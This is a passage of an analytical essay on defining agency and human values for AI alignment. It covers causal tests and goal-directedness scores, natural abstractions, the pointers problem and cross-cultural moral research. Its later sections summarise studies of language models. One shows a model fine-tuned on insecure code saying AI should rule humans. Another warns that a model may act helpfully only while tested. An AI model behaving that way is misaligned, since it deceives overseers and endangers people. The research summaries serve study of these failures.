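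Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with 90% probability and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it heads left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets worse, and the mouse slips 75% of the time. Heading left then gives the 70% chance. If a mouse that has learned about the ice switches direction, its choice of direction counts as a decision.

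The experimenter can also cut links to find out which outcome the decision is meant to achieve. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop responding to changes in the ice, so its position is only a means. The cheese has no further link to cut, so it counts as the goal.

To use this procedure, the experimenter must list the variables and decide which are mechanisms, meaning rules such as how slippery the ice is. The experimenter must also be able to change each mechanism and let the system learn about the change. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure identifies the right decisions and goals under five assumptions, including that agents always respond optimally.

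To test whether a thermostat is an agent, we could replace the heater it controls with a cooler. The thermostat would still turn the cooler on whenever the room was cold, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. They say the same is true of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a program for good results. The training process adapts to a new environment, but the finished policy usually doesn't, because training has stopped.

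Language models complicate this division. A person who is told that the heater now cools will act accordingly. A language model can often adapt in the same way within a conversation, although its weights stay fixed. The test therefore has to specify both what has changed and how the system is informed of the change.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out that a modeller can draw the same situation with or without mechanism variables, and that Kenton and colleagues' method finds the agent only when the drawing includes them. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* replaces the yes-or-no answer with a score for how well a goal predicts behaviour, which is closer to Dennett's idea.

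The calculation starts with a decision D and a utility function U that says how good each outcome would be. For every level of success that is possible, one constructs the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. This avoids assuming that only perfectly competent systems have goals. One then finds which of these policies best predicts the real system, and subtracts the accuracy of random guessing:

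MEG = max over π′ of E[log π′(D | observations) − log(1/n)]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. Here π′ ranges over the constructed policies, n is the number of available actions, and E is the average over what the real system does. For a single decision, π′ gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). If β is zero, the policy chooses uniformly at random, and as β grows, it approaches the optimal policy.

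A mouse that heads towards visible cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 with natural logarithms, or 0.28 bits. One that always heads towards it scores 0.69, or 1 bit. The same numbers apply to a thermostat whose goal is comfort, if the room is equally likely to be too cold or too warm at each check.

*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) sets three very different conditions for agency. The system's state must leave some uncertainty about its action (the paper calls this "choice"), the action must affect what happens next, and predicting forwards must be harder or easier than predicting backwards. The table applies the comfort score, the choice condition and Kenton and colleagues' test to five imaginary devices, assuming that the recorded state includes the temperature.

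| Device | Score for comfort (bits) | Uncertainty about its action (bits) | Adapts to a cooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat that is always correct | 1 | 0 | No |
| Thermostat that is correct 80% of the time | 0.28 | 0.72 | No |
| Switch that follows a coin toss | 0 | 1 | No |
| Switch stuck on | 0 | 0 | No |
| Thermostat that has learned which signal warms the room | 1 | 0 | Yes |

For the first three devices, the two numbers add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other. A perfect thermostat gets the highest possible score for goal-directedness under MacDermott and colleagues' formula but fails the choice condition. The coin switch has the opposite result. The choice condition also depends heavily on what the observer records. If the observer recorded only the time of day, a perfect thermostat's actions would look uncertain and it could pass.

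The stuck switch scores 0 bits for comfort but 1 bit for the goal of keeping the heater on. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that, with a flexible enough choice of utility function, any deterministic system is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so they advise against scoring a language model by the text it produces. The formula also doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it. A thermostat attached to a cooler still scores 1 bit for comfort because it reliably avoids comfort. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make such scores negative.

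An easier goal usually gives a lower score, because reaching it is weaker evidence of trying. In a simulated grid, a perfect policy scored 37.8 with one goal square and 16.8 with three, but 18.9 with four.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective. A mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it might want to eat it now or later. A thermostat's goal could be a warm sensor, a warm room or comfortable people. A theorem of MacDermott and colleagues implies that the formula can't always distinguish between such goals. If the heater affects comfort only through the room's temperature, comfort, the more distant goal, can never score higher than temperature.

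Experiments can settle some of these questions. If someone holds a candle near the sensor, the heater stays off while the room freezes, so the goal "keep the sensor warm" predicts the thermostat's behavior better than "keep the room warm". Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score means little until someone specifies the goal and the model. But two observers who specify the same goal and model will calculate the same score, which makes it considerably objective. Their other main objection, that the calculation becomes intractable when several agents respond to each other, limits the score's practical use more than its meaning.

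### Boundary, timescale and designer

Abel and colleagues argue that any judgement about agency depends on four commitments, which together form a reference frame. An observer has to decide where the system ends, which variables count as causes, what makes a goal meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. A broken thermostat that always gives the same output could be said to have that output as its goal, unless some principle rules the goal out. When a working thermostat turns on the heater as the room cools, that could count as adapting or as following one fixed rule.

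The result of Kenton and colleagues' test depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. If the boundary encloses only the thermostat, replacing the heater with a cooler changes the world around the system. If it also encloses the heater, the same replacement changes the system itself, so it cannot show whether the system adapts to its surroundings. If the boundary is extended further to include the designers, a system that did not count as an agent now does.

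Larger systems can also have goals that their parts lack. Some reinforcement learning programs consist of a critic, which predicts the reward for each action, and an actor, which uses those predictions to choose actions. Neither part maximises the reward itself, since the critic's only objective is accuracy and the actor follows the critic's predictions. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proves that, for a one-step version, modelling the two as a single reward-maximising agent is a valid simplification. An engineer who examined the actor and the critic separately could wrongly conclude that nothing in the program was pursuing the reward.

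*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) includes timescales in its definition of an agent. An agent has to last, behave like one object over a chosen period, and be able to make a difference to its surroundings within another chosen period. A thermostat makes no noticeable difference to a room within a second, but it does within an hour. The definition also specifies how the system is maintained, which matters for a thermostat that will last ten years only if somebody changes its battery. In Kenton and colleagues' test, the timescale matters most for devices that learn. A learning thermostat might take a week to adapt after its heater has become a cooler, so it would seem unable to adapt if someone watched it for only an afternoon.

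Several recent proposals set the minimum higher. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) requires standing intent, perception of a situation, a judgement of what is significant, selection within constraints, and feedback that leads to revision. An ordinary thermostat would presumably not qualify, because it never revises its rule. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) requires a system to generate its courses of action as it goes, in an environment that nobody has fully specified. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) places a cleaning robot with cameras and bump sensors at the threshold for several of its requirements. These definitions suit people who build or regulate software, because a category that included thermostats would be too broad to be useful to them.

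Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than their argument supports. Speed also depends on a reference frame, but passengers and people on the platform don't disagree about the train's speed once they have stated their frames. Similarly, "the thermostat is not an agent" and "the thermostat with its designers is an agent" are compatible because they describe different systems. Which goals are meaningful and what counts as adapting are more open to dispute. Abel and colleagues suggest possibly choosing between frames by their predictive power, which leads back to the question of why some frames predict better than others.

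### Whether agency is a natural abstraction

A thermostat's set point, the temperature at which it switches, fits the theory of natural latents well. Suppose an observer has two logs, one for Monday and one for Tuesday, that record the temperature and whether the heater was on. The observer can infer the set point quite accurately from either log alone. By Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem, any learner whose latent variable accounts for everything the two logs share must have nearly all the information about the set point.

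But the theorem doesn't show that the thermostat is an agent. One could learn the freezing point of water in the same way from records of a pond on two winter days, and nobody thinks the pond is trying to freeze at zero. To show that agency itself is a natural abstraction, one would need to find a property that systems with goals share and ponds lack.

The bacterium *E. coli* suggests why it might be useful to describe something as an agent. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth explains that a molecule on its surface keeps a high number of phosphate groups while the surrounding sugar is increasing, which keeps the bacterium swimming. If the sugar is decreasing, the bacterium stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Someone who has never heard of phosphates can still predict that a dish of bacteria will gather around a sugar cube by assuming that they want sugar. This short description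 replaces a great deal of chemistry and works for many starting positions. It has limits, since *E. coli* also swim towards some chemicals that they can't use as food, much as a thermostat can respond to the heat of a nearby candle instead of the temperature of the room.

Commenters in an online discussion of Wentworth's views disagreed about what such successes show. The critic who had questioned Wentworth about pressure argued that an agent is anything it is useful to model as having intentions. On this view, observers with different senses, goals and computing power will define agency differently because they will find different models useful. Another commenter replied that this gets the explanation backwards. People also find it useful to think in terms of oranges and planets, and scientists have succeeded by treating these as things in the world. The commenter thought that a science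 of agency should explain why the intentional stance works, which is mostly a question about the systems rather than their observers.

The commenter contrasted pressure with a concept from Dennett, the point in America with half the population on either side. Anyone can define such a point, but it explains hardly anything else. The critic answered that "useful for explaining other things" assumes a choice of which other things matter, because one can always invent more variables that depend on the point. The critic also thought that a world could favour two quite different sets of concepts, so anyone claiming convergence would have to argue from the details of our world.

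The success of the stance needs an explanation, as the commenter says, but the critic is right that an explanation might not single out one concept. Selection is a plausible explanation. Wentworth hopes to prove "selection theorems", which would describe the properties that systems tend to have when evolution or training has selected them for their results. Manufacturers similarly discard thermostats that leave rooms cold, but nothing selects ponds for freezing. Kenton and colleagues likewise think that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Selection can't be the whole explanation, though, because evolution also selected hearts for pumping blood, and few people would call a heart an agent.

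If agency is a natural abstraction, formal definitions of it should converge, so the definitions themselves are further evidence. Kenton and colleagues list seven earlier characterisations. Their paper and the one by MacDermott and colleagues share two authors and both start from Dennett, so any agreement between them is weak evidence. Their formulas give different results for an ordinary thermostat, though both distinguish a person from a rock. This supports the weaker version of the hypothesis, in which at least two useful abstractions lie close to the word "agent". One is behaviour that can be predicted from a goal, and the other is behaviour that changes when its consequences change.

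The distinction between these abstractions matters for AI safety. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with harmful objectives may behave helpfully because helpfulness serves those objectives. A goal that predicts the system's behaviour during testing could then fail to predict its behaviour afterwards. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their score applies only to the circumstances in which it is measured, and suggest that changing the system's environment, as Kenton and colleagues do, might help distinguish true goals from spurious ones.

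### Agency that people ascribe

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) observes that AI researchers apply much looser conditions for agency than people who study human behaviour do. None of the formulas above refers to promises, duties or courts, although people often ask who the agent was because they want to know who is responsible for what happened.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat personhood as a status that a community confers. It consists of a bundle of rights and responsibilities, which can differ between entities. Under maritime law, for example, a court can arrest a ship, hear a case against it and sell it to pay for damage, although nobody thinks that the ship intended anything. This is useful because the ship is in the harbour, while its owners may be abroad or hidden behind other companies. In 2017, New Zealand made the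 Whanganui River a legal person, in recognition of its place in Māori life as an ancestor. Leibo and colleagues conclude that people invent concepts of personhood, rather than discovering them, in order to solve problems.

The French sociologist Bruno Latour attributes agency more widely. He counts anything that makes a difference to what others do as an actor, including a thermostat. In *Pandora's Hope* (1999), he rejects both the claim that guns kill people and the claim that people kill people. He argues that a person holding a gun is a new, combined actor, who can do things the person alone could not and may want things the person alone would not. Similarly, a caretaker who once watched a thermometer and fed a boiler has handed part of that job to a thermostat, and the two together keep the building warm.

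The anthropologist Lucy Suchman studied people struggling with a photocopier's help system while working at Xerox. In *Human–Machine Reconfigurations* (2007), she argues that the capacity to act belongs to particular arrangements of people and things. When people describe part of an arrangement as an autonomous machine, they draw a boundary, and she wants them to take responsibility for where they draw it. For example, saying that a thermostat "decides" when to heat a building leaves out the caretaker who programs it and the engineer who repairs it. Suchman does not conclude that people and machines are alike, and she treats accountability as part of the question of agency.

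Suchman therefore agrees with Abel and colleagues that the boundary is a choice, but they would judge the choice differently. A boundary that gives excellent predictions can still hide the people who should be held responsible for the result. Rajcic and Søgaard move partway towards the social view. They propose that measures of goal-directedness should draw on simulations of social practices, because people have never had to settle what counts as wanting something.

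### Companies as a test case

A company can be an agent in either the formal or the social sense, so companies are a good test of whether the two accounts compete. If both accounts describe one concept, they should classify companies the same way, apart from occasional mistakes.

Whether a group behaves like a single agent depends on how it makes decisions. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and tried to predict the new levels of pollution by treating each country as one agent with its own utility function. They compared the errors in these predictions with the errors from assuming that pollution would stay the same.

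| Voting rule | Change in error from treating countries as agents |
|---|---|
| Voters pay for the effect of their votes on others | 95.0% lower |
| The median vote wins | 88.6% lower |
| One randomly chosen citizen decides | 9.3% higher |

Part of the last result may be due to randomness, which a single prediction can't follow. The simulation also assumes that every citizen votes to best serve their own preferences, given how everyone else votes. Even with these limits, the simulation gives a clear meaning to the claim that one organisation is more of an agent than another.

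Legal status doesn't follow this pattern. A country that picked a random citizen to make each decision would still have to keep its treaties. A shell company may have no staff and no plans beyond its owner's instructions, but it can hold property and owe tax. Conversely, a cartel that secretly fixes prices may be easy to predict as a single agent, but it is not a legal person, and courts penalise its member firms. If new managers replace a company's entire strategy, its old goals no longer predict what it does, but it still owes what it borrowed.

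There are too many mismatches, in both directions, to be errors in applying a single concept. The predictive concept groups systems by how they behave, and the other groups them by who can hold rights and who must answer for harm. People are the clearest example of both, which is probably why we use the same word for both. The concepts also influence each other. Courts consider what a defendant intended and could foresee, and directors with a legal duty to their company tend to make it behave more like a single agent.

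A formula for the predictive concept can help with one part of assigning responsibility. The threat of a fine changes behaviour only if someone adapts to it, and Kenton and colleagues test for a similar kind of adaptation. A manufacturer might design a better thermostat to avoid a fine, but the thermostat itself would not respond to one.

Kenton and colleagues' test leaves out duties. Suppose the heating in a care home fails on a cold night. The test could show that the thermostat would never have adapted to a fault in the heater, and that its designers would have. A court would also want to know who was supposed to check the heating. If the manager had ignored complaints all winter, the residents' comfort had no effect on what the manager did. On that evidence, the test would not identify keeping the residents warm as one of the manager's goals, and the court might blame the manager for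 not having that goal.

The formula also leaves out compensation. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running after its owner dies and then harms someone. They suggest a court could seize its funds. A predictive test might show whether the system would change its behavior to avoid losing the money, but the injured person could collect it either way, just as a court can sell a ship to compensate someone even though the ship doesn't adapt its behavior.

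## Judging definitions of human values

An engineer who wants an AI system to act on human values has to say what those values are, or at least what the system should try to learn. Researchers often leave the meaning of "human values" open on purpose. According to *The ambiguity of human values is a feature not a bug*, a 2025 post, the term is useful partly because it doesn't commit the speaker to a view of what kind of thing values are.

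The choice of definition can change what an AI does. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes between AI that follows instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values. Suppose a smoker tells an AI assistant to order cigarettes. Ordering them would follow the instruction and match the smoker's revealed preference, which is what past choices suggest. The smoker's ideal preference, after careful thought, might be to quit. A formula that captured one of these perfectly could still be wrong about the others.

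### The things people value

Wentworth holds that the things people value are natural abstractions, but is agnostic about whether "human values" is one. A logger and a conservationist can have the same concept of a forest and disagree about how much forest to clear for a new road. The forest is an input to their values, which include how much each of them cares about it.

Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) did not draw this distinction clearly. Wentworth asked whether ordinary machine learning could produce an AI system with human values even if nobody solved the theoretical problems. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would contain their values, but nobody would know where to look for them. Values seem easier to find in neural networks trained to predict things, because these networks often represent a concept such as "tree" with a single neuron or a simple direction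 in their internal activity. Wentworth expected "human" to work in the same way, with values as one component of the concept, much as a branching pattern is one component of "tree". He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would develop a simple representation of human values.

People would then train the system further, using feedback about what they want. Feedback is only a proxy for values, because people make mistakes when they give it. The system could score well by using the representation of values it already had, or by learning to predict the feedback, mistakes included. Wentworth hoped the feedback would be good enough to direct the system to human values but too noisy for it to learn how people err. He conceded that there may be no level of quality that meets both requirements, and gave this stage a 10–20% chance of success if the first stage works. Multiplying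 the chances for the two stages gives 7–14%, consistent with his overall estimate of about 10%. For the long run, he guessed half that.

In a comment on a December 2021 post, Wentworth explained that the 70% was the probability that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and that the inputs to human values are natural abstractions, and raised it to at least 85%. Wentworth was less certain that values themselves are a natural abstraction, mainly because they can differ widely between distant cultures. Wentworth later said that *Alignment By Default* had explained the distinction between values and their inputs poorly.

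The correction weakens the 2020 argument, even though the probability rose from 70% to 85%. The second stage requires the system to represent values, and a system can represent forests and roads without representing how people would trade one for the other. The 85% therefore can't simply replace the 70% in the calculation.

The conditions for a natural latent show why values are harder to define. Anything stable about a person affects both their choices in January and their choices in June, so a learner that accounts for everything the two batches share will capture the person's stable values, along with their habits, income and regular mistakes. If a commuter misses the same train every week, the records may not show whether the commuter values sleep or misjudges the walk to the station. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone can't separate an irrational person's preferences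 from their errors, and that favouring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem.

The shared information also depends on whose choices are in the batches. If they come from two people in one village, it includes the village's customs, much of which would disappear if the people came from opposite sides of the world. "This person's values", "this village's values" and "human values" are therefore different latent variables, and the last may contain too little information to determine what a machine should do.

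It is also unclear what it would mean for values to be natural. A commenter compared a sphere with the shape of a human body. Aliens would probably have a concept of a sphere before meeting anyone from Earth, but they would need a concept of the human shape only after meeting people. The commenter thought that human values are like the human shape, and that even then there might be several valid ways to say what a person values. The claim that values are natural in this sense is much easier to defend. It gives a reason to expect AI systems to learn about human values, but no reason to expect them to develop such values on their own.

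### The pointers problem

Even if people's values were consistent, it would be hard to tell a machine what they are about. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) explains why, using an idealised person who chooses the action A that maximises

E[u(X) | do(A)]

X stands for all the variables in the person's model of the world, and u measures how good each combination of their values would be. E is the average over what the person considers possible, and do(A) means that the person brings A about rather than merely observing it.

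Most of the variables u depends on are latent. People care about trees and other people, not about the light that reaches their eyes. They also care about things they will never learn. Someone may hope that a friend who vanished ten years ago is happy, and would not be satisfied by a forged letter saying so. People want u itself to be high, but they can consult only their estimate of it.

Suppose an AI system tries to learn u by showing people pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In some of the worlds, a genocide is under way in a remote country. People rank such a world low when they see mass graves in a news picture, but otherwise they don't notice the killing. The system may then conclude that people prefer genocides that stay out of the news.

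Asking people to rank the system's possible actions doesn't solve this, because they would have to predict the consequences. Some actions might not fit into their model of the world, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a medieval farmer's. Watching what people do doesn't solve it either, because a person may care about the happiness of strangers whom none of their choices affect, and we couldn't infer from those choices how much they care.

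The difficulty is greatest when a variable in the person's model corresponds to nothing in the world. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy. If the AI system uses that person's model, it will make bad predictions. If it uses its own model, which has no ghosts, u loses an input and is undefined.

Natural latents offer a partial solution. If "tree" is a natural latent and the AI system meets the conditions of Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, the system's model contains something the human word can refer to. This is why Wentworth's claim about inputs matters. Natural latents don't help with ghosts, though, and such cases are common, since billions of people care about what happens to souls.

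One commenter on the post thought that no outsider should impose a solution, because people also have preferences about how to translate their concepts. Someone who stops believing in ghosts might decide that they had cared about honouring the dead all along, while someone else might stop caring. No theorem about latent variables can determine which of them is right. When a person's values depend on things like ghosts, finding out what they value partly means letting them decide.

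### If human concepts do not translate

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, doubts that an AI system would think in human concepts at all. Wentworth disagrees, and in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) he traces most of their other disagreements to this one.

The post describes a world in which the natural abstraction hypothesis fails badly, so that no faithful translation of human concepts would fit inside a powerful AI system. Nobody could give the system human values or rely on it to follow instructions, because it couldn't represent what the words meant. If its goal were to keep humans around, it would preserve its own version of "human", and might replace people with something that fitted that version equally well and needed fewer resources. Researchers who examined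 its workings would find only rough correlations with human concepts. Wentworth says a 99% chance of doom would be reasonable in such a world, and gives a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about the concepts.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments with a more moderate position than the one Wentworth had described. He would not be surprised to find recognisable thoughts about electrons in an AI system. He expects an AI system's concepts to diverge more from human ones when they are about what one can do with things, and most when they are "reflective", meaning that their boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. "Easy to understand" is reflective because what is easy depends on who is trying to understand. A system without anything like effort might have no such concept. Yudkowsky considers both human values and corrigibility (an AI system's willingness to let people correct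 it) heavily reflective.

When asked for examples, one participant listed "appealing" as reflective, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as not. Another objected to "marriage". After a legal divorce and a Catholic annulment, a priest may say that two people were never married, while their neighbours say that they were. But the priest and the neighbours have the same kind of brain, and they disagree because their institutions have different rules. An alien could learn both sets of rules without sharing anyone's feelings. But "appealing" might be hard for an alien to learn even if every human community agreed about it. Value concepts can have both problems. What counts as a humiliating punishment, for instance, depends on local custom and on what humiliation feels like.

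Another commenter offered the best answer to Yudkowsky. Human values do depend on what goes on inside people, but so does human behaviour, and representing what people are trying to achieve is an efficient way for a system to predict what they will do. Representing what they would want after more thought would also help. A teacher who knows the right answer can better predict students' wrong answers, and people who struggle to describe their ideals are like those students.

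This answer works for situations like those the system has learned from, but it is less convincing for new ones. A commenter on Wentworth's 2025 update argued that how people's values develop as they learn and reflect depends on how human minds are built, so a mind built differently could know what people value today and still extend those values differently. A system might need something close to a working model of human reflection to predict what people would come to think of a technology nobody has imagined.

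Yudkowsky suspected that their larger disagreement was about whether machine learning can reliably direct a system towards any chosen goal, even one that the system represents well. Wentworth, who doesn't expect ordinary training to do this either, replied that they probably agree. Their dispute about concepts is narrower than it first appears, because both expect a powerful system to have some human concepts and neither thinks that having them would be enough.

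### Norms that need not converge

Wentworth and Yudkowsky both treat human values as something for an AI system to find. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) question whether there is a single set of values to find. They argue that much alignment research relies on an unstated "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would eventually agree on a single ethics. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace to get an equally consistent geometry that suits curved surfaces better. Leibo and colleagues likewise replace convergence with the assumption that disagreement will last.

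On their account, moral norms are conventions that groups maintain by rewarding and punishing behaviour. Children learn which actions bring disapproval, usually without learning why. Some rules prevent serious harm and others are arbitrary, but breaking either kind may bring the same reaction. People therefore can't tell by introspection which of their rules any society would need and which are particular to their own. Fairness may mean equal shares, shares according to need, shares according to effort, or respect for rank, and each meaning supports different institutions.

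They argue that methods for handling conflict, such as courts, legislatures and habits of compromise, hold a diverse society together. A litigant who thinks a ruling is wrong can still accept it out of respect for the court or fear of the police. The quilt in their title comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing very different patches together. They recommend letting communities adapt AI systems to their own norms and dividing authority over those systems among many bodies.

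Their main target is "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. The criticism is partly unfair, because they quote the start of Yudkowsky's definition and stop just before it limits the proposal to cases "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges". The proposal therefore doesn't assume that people would agree about everything. It is fair, though, to object that it gives people's imagined, better-informed wishes more authority than their actual ones.

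A commenter on their essay objected that some practices are atrocities, and didn't want to compromise with a community that considered one essential to its culture. Leibo and colleagues don't think that every practice is acceptable. They say that peaceful coexistence often depends on widely held norms that people made and can defend without believing them to be timeless, including the condemnation of war crimes. But they defend such norms mostly because the norms prevent destructive conflict, and some terrible arrangements have been stable. Slavery, for example, lasted for centuries in many places. Someone who thinks slavery was wrong even when nobody could rebel needs a reason other than stability.

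They also extend their argument about moral norms to matters of fact, on the grounds that standards of evidence vary between cultures as much as other norms do. Yet they call convergence an empirical question and cite psychological research to show that disagreements persist. That research can support their case only if some standards of evidence are better than local custom. Their argument about moral norms doesn't depend on the claim about facts.

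None of this contradicts Wentworth's claim about inputs. Communities can disagree permanently about what is fair while sharing the concepts of a harvest, a family and a day's work. An AI system could also learn that one group considers bluntness honest and another considers it rude. But lasting disagreement means "human values" cannot name a single target. Gabriel drew a similar conclusion in 2020 and proposed looking for fair principles that people with different beliefs could support.

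### What people agree about

How much people agree is partly an empirical question. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse tested the theory that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation. They searched anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies around the world for moral judgements of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting other people's property.

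Of 962 such judgements, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people could admire someone for stealing openly because it showed that the thief was not afraid. Most of the seven behaviours appeared as moral goods in most of the societies, and no region stood out as lacking them.

This is good evidence that human moralities overlap far more than they would if norms were arbitrary. It also suggests that they overlap because any group of people who live together will face similar problems. But the researchers searched only for cooperative behaviour, so their near-unanimous result doesn't cover rules about food, sex or the sacred. They also recorded whether each society approved of a behaviour, but didn't compare how strongly. For example, an official who gives a job to a cousin is helping a relative, but may be cheating the wider group. Two societies could praise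 loyalty to both family and group and still disagree about whether the official is a good person.

Researchers find more variation when they ask for more specific judgements. In *Small-Scale Societies Exhibit Fundamental Variation in the Role of Intentions in Moral Judgment* (2016), Barrett and colleagues gave people in ten societies short stories about someone who caused harm or broke a rule, either on purpose or by accident. People in every society took intentions into account to some degree, but how much varied greatly between societies and kinds of offence.

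Henrich and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic Man" in Cross-Cultural Perspective*, had people in 15 small-scale societies play a game with real money. One player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money among the Machiguenga of Peru to more than half in Lamalera, an Indonesian village where people hunt whales in large crews. In two groups in Papua New Guinea, people often rejected offers of more than half. The researchers connected this with local gift-giving customs, in which accepting a large gift creates an obligation.

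Most of these players would probably have agreed that one should be fair, so agreement on the name of a virtue is weak evidence that people agree on what it requires. *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (Klingefjord, 2024) criticizes instructions that tell an AI model to support "freedom" for this reason, since the word leaves unclear when or how it applies. In the extreme case, everyone agrees that good states of the world are better than bad ones, but the agreement is useless because they disagree about which states are good.

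A shared name does rule out some meanings, however. Nobody in the 60 societies seems to have used a word for bravery to praise running away from every danger. The philosopher Michael Walzer calls such broad agreements "thin" morality and the detailed code of a particular community "thick" morality. Leibo and colleagues use the distinction to argue that people who try to write down thin principles end up importing their own thick ones. The evidence supports a shared thin morality with real content, but not the idea that someone could work out the thick versions from the thin one.

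These studies may also be measuring something other than values. In *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025), Wentworth argues that human values and goodness don't match, and that defining one as the other can't make them match. Wentworth's *Rejecting "Goodness" Does Not Mean Hammering The Defect Button* (2025) treats "goodness" as something that spreads from person to person. The anthropologists' records mostly describe what communities praise, and people who praise deference to elders may privately resent it.

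The separation is hard to maintain in practice. Wentworth accepts that an ideal someone learned from others becomes one of their real values once it motivates them. A critic replied that most empathy is learned this way, because it took generations of moral teaching to make people care about strangers' orphans. If the critic is even partly right, removing every value that came from society would leave a much smaller and harsher set than most people want machines to respect.

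### What language models represent and how they act

Language models provide a different kind of evidence, since researchers can put thousands of questions to them. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving money or saving lives. They fitted a formula in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and some random variation with variance σ²(x):

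P(the model prefers x to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If x's average utility is 1 unit higher than y's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The formula fitted the larger and more capable models better. They had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, and the value they gave a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results. Their utilities were also more similar to one another's. Few people would defend some of the models' preferences. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that a life in some countries was worth many times as much as a life in others.

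Greater coherence therefore does not guarantee human values, or good ones. The growing similarity between models is some evidence of convergence, but the models might agree only because they learn from much the same human writing.

It is also uncertain how well such questions measure a model's values. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested surveys that compare models' values with those of human cultures. Small changes in question format changed the results considerably. A model that resembled one culture on some issues often didn't resemble it on others, and telling a model to take a particular culture's point of view had erratic effects.

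Both papers can be right. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers. If a model always picks the first option, this method treats it as indifferent, which is reasonable. But an average can be stable even when the individual answers are not, and it then depends on the mix of questions as well as on the model. Predicting what a model will do with one user's request requires knowing how it responds to that wording.

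In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers requests for code with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. When they then asked it a set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. It said, for instance, that AI should rule over humans. The original model gave no such answers. In a control experiment, the users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Training on these examples had no such effect, though the code was nearly identical, so the model must have been responding to what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

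Later studies looked for the mechanism. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature associated with morally bad characters that became more active after this kind of training. Increasing its activity made the model behave badly, and reducing it restored good behaviour. Training on a few hundred examples of good conduct also undid much of the damage. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo and colleagues trained copies of a model on different kinds of harmful advice. They used a direction in one copy's internal activity to suppress bad behaviour in others.

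These results partly support Wentworth's 2020 picture. Models seem to have a compact representation of something like bad character, which connects insecure code with contempt for people. A few hundred examples could hardly teach a model human morality from nothing, so the model had probably kept most of what it knew. But this concept of bad character may come from fiction and commentary, where villains tend to be bad in many ways. All the copies in the second study started from the same model, so their agreement isn't evidence that independent learners would converge.

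The same results show that a system can represent human values without acting on them. A confidence trickster has to understand what a victim values in order to exploit it. A predictive system likewise needs to represent human values to forecast what people will do, whether or not it acts on those values. Conversely, a lift that stops when something blocks its doors protects people without representing anything they care about. A claim that an AI system "has human values" could therefore mean that researchers can find the values inside it, that it describes them correctly when asked, or that they govern what it does. Betley and colleagues changed a model's behaviour with a small dataset, and probably left most of its knowledge of right and wrong intact.

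### One utility function

The formula that alignment researchers most often use for values is the one that economists use for agents, with a single utility function U over outcomes:

choose a to maximise Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

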